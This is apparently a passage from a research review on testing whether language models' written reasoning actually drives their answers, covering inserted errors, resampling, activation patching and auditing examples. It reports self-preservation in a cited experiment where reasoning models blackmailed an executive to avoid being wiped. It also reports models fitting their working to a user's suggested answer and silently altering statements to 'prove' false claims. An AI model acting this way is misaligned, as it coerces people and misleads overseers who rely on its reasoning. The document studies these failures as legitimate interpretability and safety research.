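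The model often recovered openly, expressing doubt about earlier steps. About 15% of sentences in ordinary reasoning expressed such doubt. This share rose sharply after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. Adding the word "Wait" after the change improved recovery on the logic problems, by up to 20.5 percentage points when the model had to recover from an unrelated train of thought.

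Recovery can make the chain of thought much longer. A wrong step lengthened it by 9% to 32% in eight of the models and by 390% in Phi-4-reasoning-plus, while a paragraph of irrelevant text lengthened it by 53% to 665%. An auditor who records only the final answer would miss this extra reasoning, which is a sign that the model did not ignore the change.

Paraphrasing, by contrast, shortened the reasoning in seven of the nine models, by about 60% in three of them, and lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. By Lanham and colleagues' logic, the drop in accuracy could mean that the original wording carried hidden information. Von Recum and colleagues have a simpler explanation, which is that their paraphrases removed expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style and checked themselves less.

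A third study, *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), found many more failures because it defined failure differently. The researchers had OpenAI's o3 write flawed arguments for wrong answers to 7,186 problems, and placed each argument at the start of a model's reasoning. They used only cases in which the argument contradicted the model's own conclusion, since an unchanged answer would otherwise be uninformative. To pass, a model's reasoning and answer had to agree both with and without the inserted argument, unless the model identified the flaw that made it change course. The argument also had to change either the reasoning's conclusion or the answer.

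Across twelve open reasoning models, 49.7% of outputs failed. The pass rate was 24% on code, 28% on maths and 70% on legal questions. Han and colleagues think this is because a model has to fix an error in maths or code before it can finish, which leads to silent corrections, while a legal argument can often continue from a doubtful premise.

The 49.7% failure rate is not a rate of rationalization. A model that silently corrects 418 to 408 fails the test, although its answer may have come from the question and from sound arithmetic. A model that openly rejects the flawed argument and returns to its first answer also fails under Han and colleagues' definition of influence, because neither conclusion has changed. They report that most failures came from disagreement within the output after the insertion, so this second problem probably affects a minority of cases.

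### Edits with a predicted answer

A changed answer can also be ambiguous. When Lanham and colleagues' second model changed 24% to 20% in the television problem, the working gave 6%, which was not among the options. The tested model chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was closer. The edit clearly had an effect, but 4.67% does not follow from the edited number.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, avoid this by working out in advance which answer each edit should produce. Their problems are chains of made-up facts in the form "The r of X is Y". The model starts from one name and follows two to six links to reach another, writing down each name on the way. The names are invented, so the model cannot remember the answer from training. For each step, the researchers change one fact so that the step leads to a different name, and make sure the prompt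 contains the facts needed to get from there to a new final answer.

They then tested each step in two ways. In the behavioural test, they replaced the name in the model's written reasoning and let it continue. In the causal test, they left the text unchanged and patched in activations from a run in which the model had written the other name. They counted a step as used to reach the answer only if the final answer changed to the predicted one, and they counted any other change as disruption.

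| Test on Qwen3-4B | Answers that flipped to the target |
|---|---|
| Editing the written name | 88.2% |
| Patching the original fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Patching the written name at layer 8 | 76.9% |
| The same patch at a random position | 11.3% |

The model used most of its written steps, and used them for their content. On the same items, the behavioural score was 11.4 percentage points higher than the causal score. Only the text edit flipped the answer in 111 cases, and only the patch did in 14. The gap was widest on the easiest problems, those with two links, where it was 20.2 points, compared with 6.6 points on problems with six. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less, and its causal score fell from 68.4% with two links to 29.7% with six.

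Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that behavioural tests overstate how much the answer depends on the steps. That may be partly right, but patching could also understate it. A patch leaves the original name in the text, where the lower layers still process it, so the model gets conflicting signals. With a text edit, the model gets only the new name at that step. In their control, they patch the fact in the prompt, which is supposed to give the highest score a patch can achieve. That score is 83%, below the behavioural score, so part of the gap between the behavioural and patching results must come from the limits of patching. They acknowledge that the two interventions give the model different information. They also tested only two small models on one kind of lookup.

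Predicting which answer an edit should produce is useful even without access to activations. In the pen problem, an answer of 360 is much better evidence that the model used the altered step than 342 would be, since the edit could produce 342 just by disrupting the model's calculation.

### Resampling from a sentence

An inserted error is text that the model did not choose to write. Resampling avoids this by having the model write the passage again. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, removed one sentence from a chain of thought, let the model continue from that point 100 times, and compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. Some of the new sentences said nearly the same thing as the old one, so they kept only those that differed in meaning. The importance of a sentence $S$ is then

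$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

where $A$ is the answer when $S$ stays, $A'$ is the answer when another sentence $T$ takes its place, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two distributions of answers are.

Researchers studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculated 20, using four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three. In its thirteenth sentence, the model switched to converting the number to decimal. It got 419,430, calculated that this needs 19 binary digits, identified the conflict with 20 and eventually explained it.

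Resampling shows that the chance of a correct answer rises steeply at the thirteenth sentence. Cutting the reasoning short right after that sentence misses the rise, because the model has a plan but has not yet done the conversion. Across the problems, calculations seemed to matter most when Bogdan and colleagues forced an immediate answer. When they let the model continue, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more, because the calculations tended to follow from them. In the binary problem, the model's later working overturned its first answer, which is the reverse of rationalization.

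If two passages would each have been enough to produce the answer, removing either one changes nothing, so the method makes both look unimportant. Bogdan and colleagues list this as a limitation. A model may also write a removed idea again a few sentences later, so in *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues kept resampling until an idea stayed out of the text, and counted how many attempts that took.

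Macar and colleagues used this method on a scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Four reasoning models sometimes resorted to blackmail, with remarks in their reasoning such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". It took about one to four attempts to remove these remarks, and their absence had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences about planning the blackmail had more effect. They suggest that the remarks about survival are more like post-hoc rationalization than a cause. They note that they tested only the written reasoning, so an unwritten drive for self-preservation could still have played a part.

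A step that affects the answer may still be part of a rationalization, as in the football example. In another of Macar and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants whose CVs were the same except for names suggesting different genders and ethnicities. The names changed how often certain reasons appeared, such as the applicant being overqualified, and those reasons changed the decision. On average, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the gap in interview decisions between Black women and White men. That estimate comes from a regression, not resampling.

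### Whether the answer follows the prompt or the steps

To find out what else an answer depends on, an experimenter can hold the steps fixed and change the prompt. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, combined both tests and sorted the results into four causal structures:

- *Chain*: the prompt affects the steps, and only the steps affect the answer.
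- *Common cause*: the prompt affects the steps and the answer separately, and the steps do not affect the answer.
- *Full connection*: the prompt and the steps both affect the answer.
- *Isolation*: neither has a detectable effect on it.

Researchers changed the model's written steps by supplying perfect working or by corrupting the model's own. They changed the prompt by rewording the instructions or adding a user's wrong suggestion. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo on three tasks.

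| Task | Its own steps | Perfect steps | Corrupted steps | Perfect steps and a wrong suggestion | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 74.2% | 100% | 1.8% | 100% | Chain |
| Multiplication | 45.4% | 63.8% | 0% | 48.8% | Full connection |
| Addition | 78.2% | 76.8% | 76.4% | 19.8% | Common cause |

Corrupting the steps also made almost no difference. When the model's own working was wrong, it still gave the right sum 65% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 74% of the time. Bao and colleagues call this explaining instead of reasoning. A user's wrong suggestion, however, cut accuracy to 19.8%, even when the working was perfect. Ignoring sound steps to follow a cue is far stronger evidence of a fault than giving right answers after wrong steps, which looks harmless by itself because the model could evidently add without the working.

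Bao and colleagues classified 24 combinations of model and task. Ten were full connections, five common causes, five isolations and only four chains. These categories are less firm than they sound because they depend on statistical significance. A wrong suggestion lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.5 points on one logic task and by 1.7 points on another, but only the smaller drop counted as an effect, because that task had about three times as many questions. "Isolation" is also an odd label because Bao and colleagues never changed the problem itself, so a model that solved it directly and ignored everything else would appear isolated.

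*Correlation or Causation* (2025) repeats this kind of analysis and finds a stronger link from steps to answers in reasoning models than in ordinary ones, with the strongest link in those trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Han and colleagues found that adding such training lowered the share of outputs that passed their test, from 60% to 46% in one model family and from 61% to 51% in another. The two studies measure different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. A model can rely heavily on its steps and still correct a planted error without mentioning it.

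### How difficulty changes the inference

Lanham and colleagues directly tested the effect of difficulty, using sums of 2 to 16 numbers. A model of a given size more often gave the same answer with and without written working when the sum was easier.

The pattern holds in reasoning models. Boppana and colleagues used their probes to decide when to stop the reasoning early, which saved up to 80% of the tokens on general exam questions and up to 30% on graduate-level science, at similar accuracy. In smaller models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, the final answer to the exam questions became predictable later in the reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) find in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that a model often moves from passing guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before it stops reasoning. Later steps don't change the answer's probability and may be redundant. But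 the answer can still have come from the earlier steps, so a long unused ending doesn't make the whole chain of thought post hoc.

Difficulty therefore determines how much an auditor can learn from an unchanged answer. Suppose a model can solve an easy problem without written steps 95% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time. After someone corrupts a step, the model still gives the right answer, with no visible repair. If the model was solving the problem itself, we would expect this result about 95% of the time on the easy problem and 5% on the hard one. If it took the right answer from a hint, we might expect the result 95% of the time on both. The result therefore favours neither explanation on the easy problem, but favours the hint by 19 to 1 on the hard one.

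This calculation assumes that the model could not have corrected the altered step without writing out the correction. A long proof may be far too hard for a model to complete without written working, yet include a step as easy as 17 × 24. If that step is altered, the model can silently correct it and still rely on the rest of the text. The auditor therefore has to test the difficulty of both the whole problem and the altered step by asking the model to solve each without written working.

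A different edit better distinguishes the planner from the rationalizer. Suppose the user says that 360 pens are left, and the model seems likely to give that answer. The experimenter inserts a correct step, 17 × 24 = 408, and lets the model continue. A model that can revise its plan should subtract 58 and answer 350, while a rationalizer should still answer 360, perhaps by changing the number of pens given away to 48.

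## How a test can change the process it measures

The tests in the pen problem assume that the model uses an altered number the same way it uses one it wrote itself. In *Schrödinger’s CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption on simple sums and found that an edit can change which parts of the text the model relies on.

### One wrong digit in a sum

They asked GPT-OSS-20B to add pairs of three-digit numbers. They chose these sums because the model may be able to do them without written steps, so it was an open question whether it used the steps it wrote. They put its working into a fixed format and made 256 versions that differed only in the numbers. For 123 + 456, the working would be:

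```
123 + 456 = 123 + 400 + 50 + 6
= 123 + 400 = 523, 523 + 50 = 573, 573 + 6 = 579.
So the sum is 579.
```

The first experiment changed one digit and examined only the model's next number. If the second 523 becomes 623, a model that adds what is written should continue with 673. Across five steps, the next number followed the altered digit 39.3% of the time on average. At the final step, where the model only has to copy the total it has just written, it followed the edit about half the time and otherwise gave the original total.

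Kang and colleagues conclude that in at least half of those cases, the model had determined its answer independently of the chain of thought. That conclusion is too strong, because the edit leaves the rest of the working intact. If the edit changes the first 579 to 679, the model can still compute 579 from the "573 + 6" just before it.

Another of their tests shows how much the unedited text matters. The number 523 appears twice in the working, and they changed each copy alone and both together.

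| What they changed | How often the next sum followed the change |
|---|---|
| The first 523 | 9.4% |
| The second 523 | 21.1% |
| The second 523 and the 123 + 400 before the first | 52.7% |
| Both copies of 523 | 100% |

When both copies were changed to 623, the model always continued with 673, even though the text then said that 123 + 400 is 623. So the model usually departed from the text when two copies of a number disagreed, but a false sum alone did not make it do so. The answer given to the user showed the same pattern. Changing only the last statement of the total never changed the answer, but after changes to the last two, the answer followed the edit 99.2% of the time.

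Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses an example from philosophy to explain why tests like this can go wrong. Two people throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if we take away either throw, so removing one cause at a time makes it look as if neither mattered. Mueller noted that nobody had yet demonstrated such redundancy among the components of a large language model. The two copies of 523 in the written text come close to this kind of redundancy.

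### What the model writes after an edit

In the second experiment, the model wrote the rest of the working itself. Two people labelled 60 continuations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all 3,072.

| What the model did | By hand | By Claude |
|---|---|---|
| *Correction*: pointed out the error and fixed it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| *Following through*: carried the error into a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
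| *Recovery*: added a step that brought the working back to the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| *Override*: kept the error in the working but gave the right answer | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The hand-labelled sample covers only five sums, each edited in 12 places, which may explain some of the difference between the columns.

Kang and colleagues treat correction and following through as signs of reasoning, and recovery and override as signs of justification. In their example of recovery, the model was adding 175 to 252, and the edit made it start by adding 500 instead of 100. It continued with "− 325", which gives the right total of 427. Nobody would subtract 325 there except to reach an answer they already had or could work out from the question.

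They are also cautious about the corrections. A model that writes "Wait" may have checked the step, or it may only have detected that the step doesn't lead to the answer it already predicts. An explicit correction is therefore weaker evidence of genuine reasoning than it looks.

### How the model avoids the altered number

Kang and colleagues next ran two experiments on the model's internals at the step that uses the second 523, where editing the text had worked only 21.1% of the time. In the first, they patched in activations for the altered number at a single layer each time. They took these activations from a run on a different problem, such as 123 + 556, in which 623 is the correct running total.

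Patches at layers 5 to 19 mostly made the model follow the altered number, while earlier and later patches mostly left the original result in place. Late patches may fail because the model has already used the original number. After an early patch, most of the model's layers still process the altered number alongside text that contradicts it, much as they would if the text had been edited. Kang and colleagues suggest that the first few layers detect the contradiction and mark the number as suspect. A patch in the middle layers would then overwrite that mark with activations from a run that had no contradiction.

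They tested this explanation by patching every layer up to a given one, so that the early layers were altered too. The pattern was very similar, which suggests that the mark is in the altered number's own residual stream rather than in something later tokens pick up from the early layers.

If the model discounts the number, it should pay less attention to it, and forcing the usual attention should restore the number's influence. To test this, the researchers recorded attention patterns from unedited runs on 20 other sums in the same format. They then edited the original 256 sums and made the model use the recorded patterns, so that it drew on the same positions in the text as in an unedited run.

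With attention frozen in this way, the model followed the altered digit 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention could adjust. Freezing could have caused this increase by disrupting the model, so a control test used attention patterns recorded from edited versions of the 20 sums. The model then followed the altered digit only 14.7% of the time, so the increase depends on using patterns from unedited sums. This is good evidence that the model detects the edit and compensates for it by drawing on other parts of the text.

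It is less clear how the model marks the number. Subtracting a "doubt" vector, which other researchers had found to increase backtracking, raised the rate from 21.1% to 56.6%, while subtracting random vectors had no meaningful effect. But the average difference between edited and unedited activations was small, and its direction was almost unrelated to the doubt vector. Kang and colleagues call these results inconclusive.

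### Rationalization caused by the experiment

A model can therefore rely on a written step in an ordinary run even if changing that step in a test leaves the answer the same. Suppose the model normally gets 573 by adding 50 to the second 523. When an experimenter changes that number, the model may use the first 523 or the original problem instead and still write 573. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't normally use the second 523.

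A model may react to the changes a test makes, which casts doubt on some claims that its reasoning is only for show. For example, *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) calls a step "decorative" if it has minimal causal effect on the model's prediction, and tests this by adding small random amounts to the numbers in the text. It also alters the surrounding steps, which helps when they repeat the same information, but the model may still react to the altered numbers. Bao and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5 gave the right sums despite corrupted working is open to the same doubt.

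The experiment can also cause the rationalization it detects. The model subtracted 325 only because someone had made it add 500. In its unedited working, it may have actually derived the answer, so how often it makes such repairs after an edit is not a measure of how often it rationalizes in ordinary use. Kang and colleagues raise this objection to Lanham and colleagues' inserted-mistake test. They add that the answer stays the same when the model openly corrects the mistake and changes when the model follows it through, although both responses suggest that the model is using its written steps.

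### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also make something look important when the model doesn't ordinarily use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction in the activations. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, and $h$ and $h'$ are the activations from two runs, the patch replaces $h$ with

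$$h + (v^{\top}h' - v^{\top}h)\,v$$

A tiny network that copies its input illustrates the problem. For an input $x$, its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second unit could affect the output but is always zero, so it is a *dormant* pathway.

Now let $v$ be an equal mix of the first two units, and patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 3. The hidden units change from $(3, 0, 3)$ to $(4, 1, 3)$, and the output changes from 3 to 5. The output changes because the patch uses a difference in the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, to activate the second, which is inactive in normal runs. The result can look as if the patch found where the network stores its input, even though it didn't.

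Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right ending is "Mary". Patching one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. If the direction had carried the information in ordinary runs, removing that part should not have weakened its effect.

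Researchers disagree about how to interpret such effects. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that Wu and colleagues argued in a reply that the effects can still be meaningful. It also points out that another direction Makelov and colleagues consider genuine had a larger effect than patching all the activations at the same place. A larger effect than the full patch is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the pathway was dormant.

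Steering carries a similar risk. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) built a small network whose decision changes when the difference between two classes' average activations is added. For one input, the decision changes only because steering activates a unit that is silent on every natural input. Cox and colleagues' vectors for early answers and Maar and colleagues' for rhymes are also differences between average activations. Comparing them with orthogonal vectors shows that the direction matters, but not that the model uses the same pathway without steering. An auditor could therefore mistake an effect of steering for evidence that an early answer controls the model's reasoning.

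### Self-repair after ablation

Ablation tends to produce the opposite error. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model as it recalled facts, such as which sport an athlete played. Later layers often made up for much of the loss. Another attention layer contributed more to the right answer, and late MLP layers that normally lowered that answer's score lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn that a component may be important even if removing it has little effect.

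Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads in several families of models. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's score, but removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. They found that repair was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

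Part of this repair is an arithmetic side effect. Before choosing a token, the model divides its residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which magnifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda, who had originally assumed the repair was intentional, estimate that this effect explains perhaps 30% of it. Similarly, the shift in attention that Kang and colleagues found after an edit need not come from a mechanism that exists to handle edits.

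Self-repair can make a test for rationalization misleading. A model might still give a hinted answer after an experimenter ablates the activations that represent it. This wouldn't show that the answer came from somewhere other than the hint, because later layers could have recovered the hint from the prompt.

### Checks on an intervention

These results call for different checks, depending on what the experimenter did and found.

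| Result | Possible error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a step changes nothing | The model used another copy of the number | Edit each copy separately, then all of them together |
| Editing a step changes nothing | The model detected the edit and avoided the number | Patch middle layers from a run in which the number is correct, or freeze attention and compare with patterns from edited runs |
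| Patching a direction changes the answer | The patch activated a dormant pathway | Patch all the activations at the same place, and remove the part of the direction that can't affect the output |
| Steering changes the answer | The model never produces such activations itself | Measure how far they are from natural ones, and repeat the test on varied prompts |
| Ablation changes nothing | Later layers compensated | Use activations from another prompt instead of zeros, freeze the rescaling, and ablate likely backups too |

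Mueller also recommends testing a suspected cause both by removing it where it is active and by adding it where it isn't. In the bottle example, having one person throw a rock when nobody else does would show that the rock can break the glass.

An auditor who can see only the text can still edit every copy of a number or use resampling, as Macar and colleagues do. The other checks need access to activations, and they are interventions too. For example, freezing attention to either pattern at the copying step made the model follow the edit less often than leaving attention free. Kang and colleagues suspect that freezing damaged the mechanism they were testing. The 73.3% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often the model uses the step in ordinary runs.

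### How far one task generalizes

Most of this evidence about written steps comes from one model, one fixed format and one kind of sum. The attention result is clearest at a single step and weaker at most others. When Kang and colleagues changed the prompt or used a small DeepSeek reasoning model, the next number nearly always followed the edit at some steps and almost never did at others. They found a similar pattern across layers in one of these setups. The work was a master's project submitted to the COLM 2026 conference, and nobody appears to have published a replication or a reply.

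We would also expect the problem to be severe in three-digit addition, because the model can check each number against another copy or recompute it from the question. On a harder problem, the model may have no other way to reach the answer, although Kang and colleagues suspect that it could still repair the easy steps.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's experiment suggests that the size of the problem depends on the task. Text edits worked more often than patches on their chains of invented names, the reverse of the result for the sums. In their prompts, the model could continue from each altered name without contradiction. A low score after an edit is therefore most doubtful when the rest of the text still supports the original answer.

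Tests that change only the prompt, as with Haiku's cosine, avoid this problem because the model writes all of the working itself.

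## A diagnosis worked from start to finish

Both of the following cases are invented, including the answer counts. In one, a user asks a model which of four minerals contains the most iron by mass, and adds, "I think it's B." The model works out a percentage for each mineral and concludes that B, hematite, has the most, without mentioning the user's opinion.

The correct answer is A, magnetite. With rounded atomic masses, such as 56 for iron and 16 for oxygen, the figures are:

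| Option | Formula | Iron | Total mass | Share of iron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Magnetite | Fe₃O₄ | 168 | 232 | 72.4% |
| B. Hematite | Fe₂O₃ | 112 | 160 | 70.0% |
| C. Siderite | FeCO₃ | 56 | 116 | 48.3% |
| D. Pyrite | FeS₂ | 56 | 120 | 46.7% |

In its reasoning, the model gives magnetite a mass of 248, as if it had a fifth oxygen atom. That lowers magnetite's iron share to 67.7%, just below hematite's.

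The model may have made a mistake and would have answered B even without the user's remark. The remark may have led it to look more closely at hematite and find what seemed a good reason. It may have trusted the user without saying so. Or it may have fitted its figures to the user's answer.

In the other case, a user asks for a proof that $a^2+b^2+c^2 \ge ab+bc+ca$ for all real numbers. The model starts from the inequality, doubles both sides and rearranges them to get

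$$(a-b)^2+(b-c)^2+(c-a)^2 \ge 0$$

which is true because squares are never negative. It then writes the steps in the opposite order as a proof. This is an ancient method. MacTutor's *Pappus on analysis and synthesis in geometry* reproduces an account by Pappus of Alexandria, who called the backward search analysis and the forward proof synthesis.

In both cases the user supplied the endpoint and the model worked towards it.

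### Twenty answers with the suggestion and twenty without

An auditor asks the mineral question 20 times without the user's remark and 20 times with it. The model answers B 3 times without the remark and 17 times with it, and all its other answers are A. If the remark made no difference, a shift this large toward B would occur in about one in 100,000 experiments.

Some of those 17 answers would have been B anyway. The share that needed the suggestion is

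$$\frac{0.85-0.15}{0.85} \approx 0.82$$

or about 14 of the 17. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this share the probability of necessity, and show that the formula is exact under two assumptions.

One is that the suggestion's presence is independent of everything else that affects the answer. That holds here because the auditor adds the suggestion to an otherwise identical prompt. It could fail if the auditor compared real conversations, since users may suggest B mostly when B is tempting. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) chooses the hinted option at random, which also prevents this problem.

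The other assumption is that the suggestion never turns an answer away from B. This could fail if a suggestion sometimes made the model look for objections to it. Some runs that would have ended in B would then end in A, so fewer of the 17 might have been B without the suggestion. Without this assumption, 82% is a minimum, and the true share could be as high as 100%.

The figure is also very uncertain because there are only twenty samples of each kind. A standard 95% interval, calculated on the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates, runs from 49% to 94%. Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, mention a simpler interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here it runs from 64% to 100%, but the method relies on large samples, and one of these counts is only three. With 100 samples of each kind and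 the same proportions, the logarithmic method would give 72% to 89%.

Some courts have accepted a doubled risk as evidence that an exposure more likely than not caused a person's disease, because at a ratio of 2 the exposure accounts for half the cases among exposed people. In the mineral case the ratio is 5.7, but the lower end of the interval is just below 2. The auditor can be confident that the suggestion affects the model, but much less confident that it caused the answer the user received.

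This calculation should be done separately for each question, because pooling many questions could hide a hint's effect. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a treatment raises the rate of an outcome from 10% to 40% in one group and lowers it from 80% to 10% in another group of equal size. The overall rate falls from 45% to 25%, yet at least 60% of the cases that occur under treatment would not have occurred without it.

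Another way to get a firmer figure is to choose questions on which the model would rarely give the hinted answer by itself, so that few matches are due to chance, as with METR's maths problems. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, then hints at a wrong answer.

### One pair of answers

In the mineral case, a single pair of runs would look motivated 72% of the time and aligned 13% of the time. In the other 15%, the hinted run would not answer B. When it does answer B, whether we label that answer "motivated" depends on what the unhinted run happened to produce, which gives no further information about the hinted answer itself.

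A single pair of answers, one with a hint and one without, can suggest an influence that doesn't exist. If a model answers B half the time whether or not it sees a hint toward B, half of its hinted B answers will be paired with a different unhinted answer, and the hint will seem to have caused the change.

Mirtaheri and Belkin, and also Young, removed most of this randomness by having the model always choose the most probable token. This makes the label repeatable, but the label then describes only one of the many texts the model could write. A hint could raise B from 15% to 45% of sampled answers without changing the conclusion of that one text.

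### Changing the endpoint

Judging by the repeated samples, slips explain only about 3 of the 17 answers. The auditor next changes the user's remark to "I think it's C" and samples 20 more answers. The model never chose C without a suggestion, but now it chooses C 14 times, A 5 times and B once.

The model argues for whichever mineral the user names, so the remark about hematite didn't just lead it to check hematite and accept it on its merits. If the model were checking, it should have rejected siderite when the user named that instead, since siderite is less than half iron.

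The model could still be treating the user's view as evidence, but it would have to weight it very heavily. If we take the sampling rates as the model's confidence, the odds on B rise from 3:17 to 17:3, a factor of 32. That increase would be justified only if the user were right about 91% of the time, assuming that mistakes fall evenly on the other three options, and nothing in the prompt suggests that the user is that accurate.

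The auditor can't ask for the proof without its endpoint, because the theorem is the task, but can replace the theorem with a false one:

$$a^2+b^2+c^2 \ge ab+bc+ca+1$$

Working backwards now leads to the claim that the three squares add up to at least 2, which is false when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are equal. By Pappus's rule, reaching something false shows that the starting claim is false too. In 18 of 20 samples, the model abandons the proof and gives this counterexample. In the other two, it drops the 1 and proves the original inequality without mentioning the change.

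Real models have often failed this test. *BrokenMath* altered 2025 competition problems to make them false, and GPT-5, the best of the eleven models tested, still produced proofs for 28.5% of them. On the proof problems, GPT-5 did so 21% of the time when it could solve the original and 47% when it couldn't. A small Qwen model produced proofs for more than half of the false statements when asked to prove them, but tried to disprove them 97.7% of the time when asked to do that instead. The direction of its argument depended heavily on the request, as in the mineral case.

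Newer models are more reliable, though not uniformly. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ask models to try to prove false research-level claims, and grade the responses in four categories:

- *0 points*: the model claims a proof.
- *1 point*: it silently proves a different statement.
- *2 points*: it admits that it changed the statement or couldn't prove it.
- *3 points*: it says that the claim is false.

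On the August 2026 problems, GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof in its 168 responses. It called the statement false in 77 and admitted that it couldn't prove it in 91. Admitting this is honest, but it is weaker evidence than calling the statement false that the model checks what it is asked to prove, because the model could also fail to prove a true theorem. Gemini 4 Argon scored 40% on the October problems, where a model that always abstained would score 67%.

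### Checking the facts and the steps

In the mineral case, when the user suggests B, 15 of the 17 B answers give magnetite's mass as 248. When the user suggests C, 13 of the 14 C answers give the correct mass, 232, but 12 of them describe siderite as the iron oxide FeO, which would make it 77.8% iron. The auditor also asks for magnetite's mass and siderite's formula on their own, 20 times each, and the model gets both right every time.

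The figure of 248 would prove little by itself, because it also appears in all three B answers given without a suggestion. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) shows that a model's written working can be only loosely connected to its answer: on the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid working. The paper cautions that the model may still have done useful reasoning internally in such cases.

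The pattern of errors is more informative. The model usually gets magnetite's mass wrong when B could not win otherwise, and usually gets it right when it makes C win by changing siderite's formula instead. The suggestion must be shaping the figures, either because the model settled on an answer before it began or because the suggestion influenced each step as the model wrote it. Trust in the user doesn't explain the pattern, since a model that deferred to the user could have kept the correct figures.

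For the proof, the auditor starts from the three squares and checks that each line follows from the one before, because working backwards can lead from a false claim to a true one. Squaring both sides of $1=-1$ gives $1=1$, for example, but $1=1$ doesn't imply $1=-1$. The model's proof passes the check. The proof assistant Lean can do such checks automatically, regardless of how the model found the proof. Dekoninck and colleagues combine Lean with a tool that stops models from changing the meaning of the statement. That tool would catch the two silent substitutions.

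### Correcting a key step

The auditor next takes one of the hinted B answers, cuts it off just before magnetite's mass, and resamples the next line until the model writes 232. This should work better than typing in the correction. In a blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues found that sentences they wrote or copied from other models or other runs of the same model had little effect. Sentences the model produced at that point in the text had much larger effects.

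The auditor lets the model continue from the corrected line 20 times. Since 72.4% is more than 70%, the model should answer A if it follows its working, but it answers A only 6 times. In 11 continuations, it gives hematite a mass of 150, which raises hematite's share to 74.7%. In the other 3, it calculates both shares correctly and chooses B anyway. When the auditor repeats the test without the user's remark, all 20 continuations end in A. So the remark keeps the model at B, and the correction alone doesn't disrupt its reasoning.

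The auditor also disturbs the proof by changing the expansion of $(a-b)^2$ from $a^2-2ab+b^2$ to $a^2-ab+b^2$. The model points out the mistake, corrects it and completes the proof. It reaches its original endpoint, as it did in the mineral case, but this time by correcting an error instead of introducing a new one.

### Reading a probe

Suppose the auditor has a probe trained to tell motivated answers from aligned ones, and it flags the mineral question before the model starts reasoning. How much weight that deserves depends on how common motivated answers are. Users are often right, so let 10% of the answers that match a suggestion be motivated. If the probe detects 80% of those and wrongly flags 15% of the rest, the chance that a flagged answer is motivated is

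$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.15} \approx 0.37$$

Out of 1,000 matching answers, the probe flags 80 motivated ones and 135 innocent ones. Of the 785 it doesn't flag, only 20 are motivated. A probe like this is more useful for choosing which answers to investigate than for deciding whether a particular answer is motivated.

These error rates are also optimistic. A probe with them would normally have an AUC of at least 0.825, slightly above Mirtaheri and Belkin's best score for distinguishing motivated cases from all others in advance. With an AUC of 0.65, their lowest score, a probe might detect 60% of motivated answers and wrongly flag 30% of the others. In that case, 18% of the answers it flagged would be motivated.

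In the mineral case, this probe adds almost no information beyond the samples. Before the reasoning starts, the activations depend only on the prompt, so the probe gives the same score to all 20 hinted runs, including the 3 that end in A. It can't show which of the 17 B answers depended on the suggestion, and the auditor has already measured how often the suggestion changes the answer.

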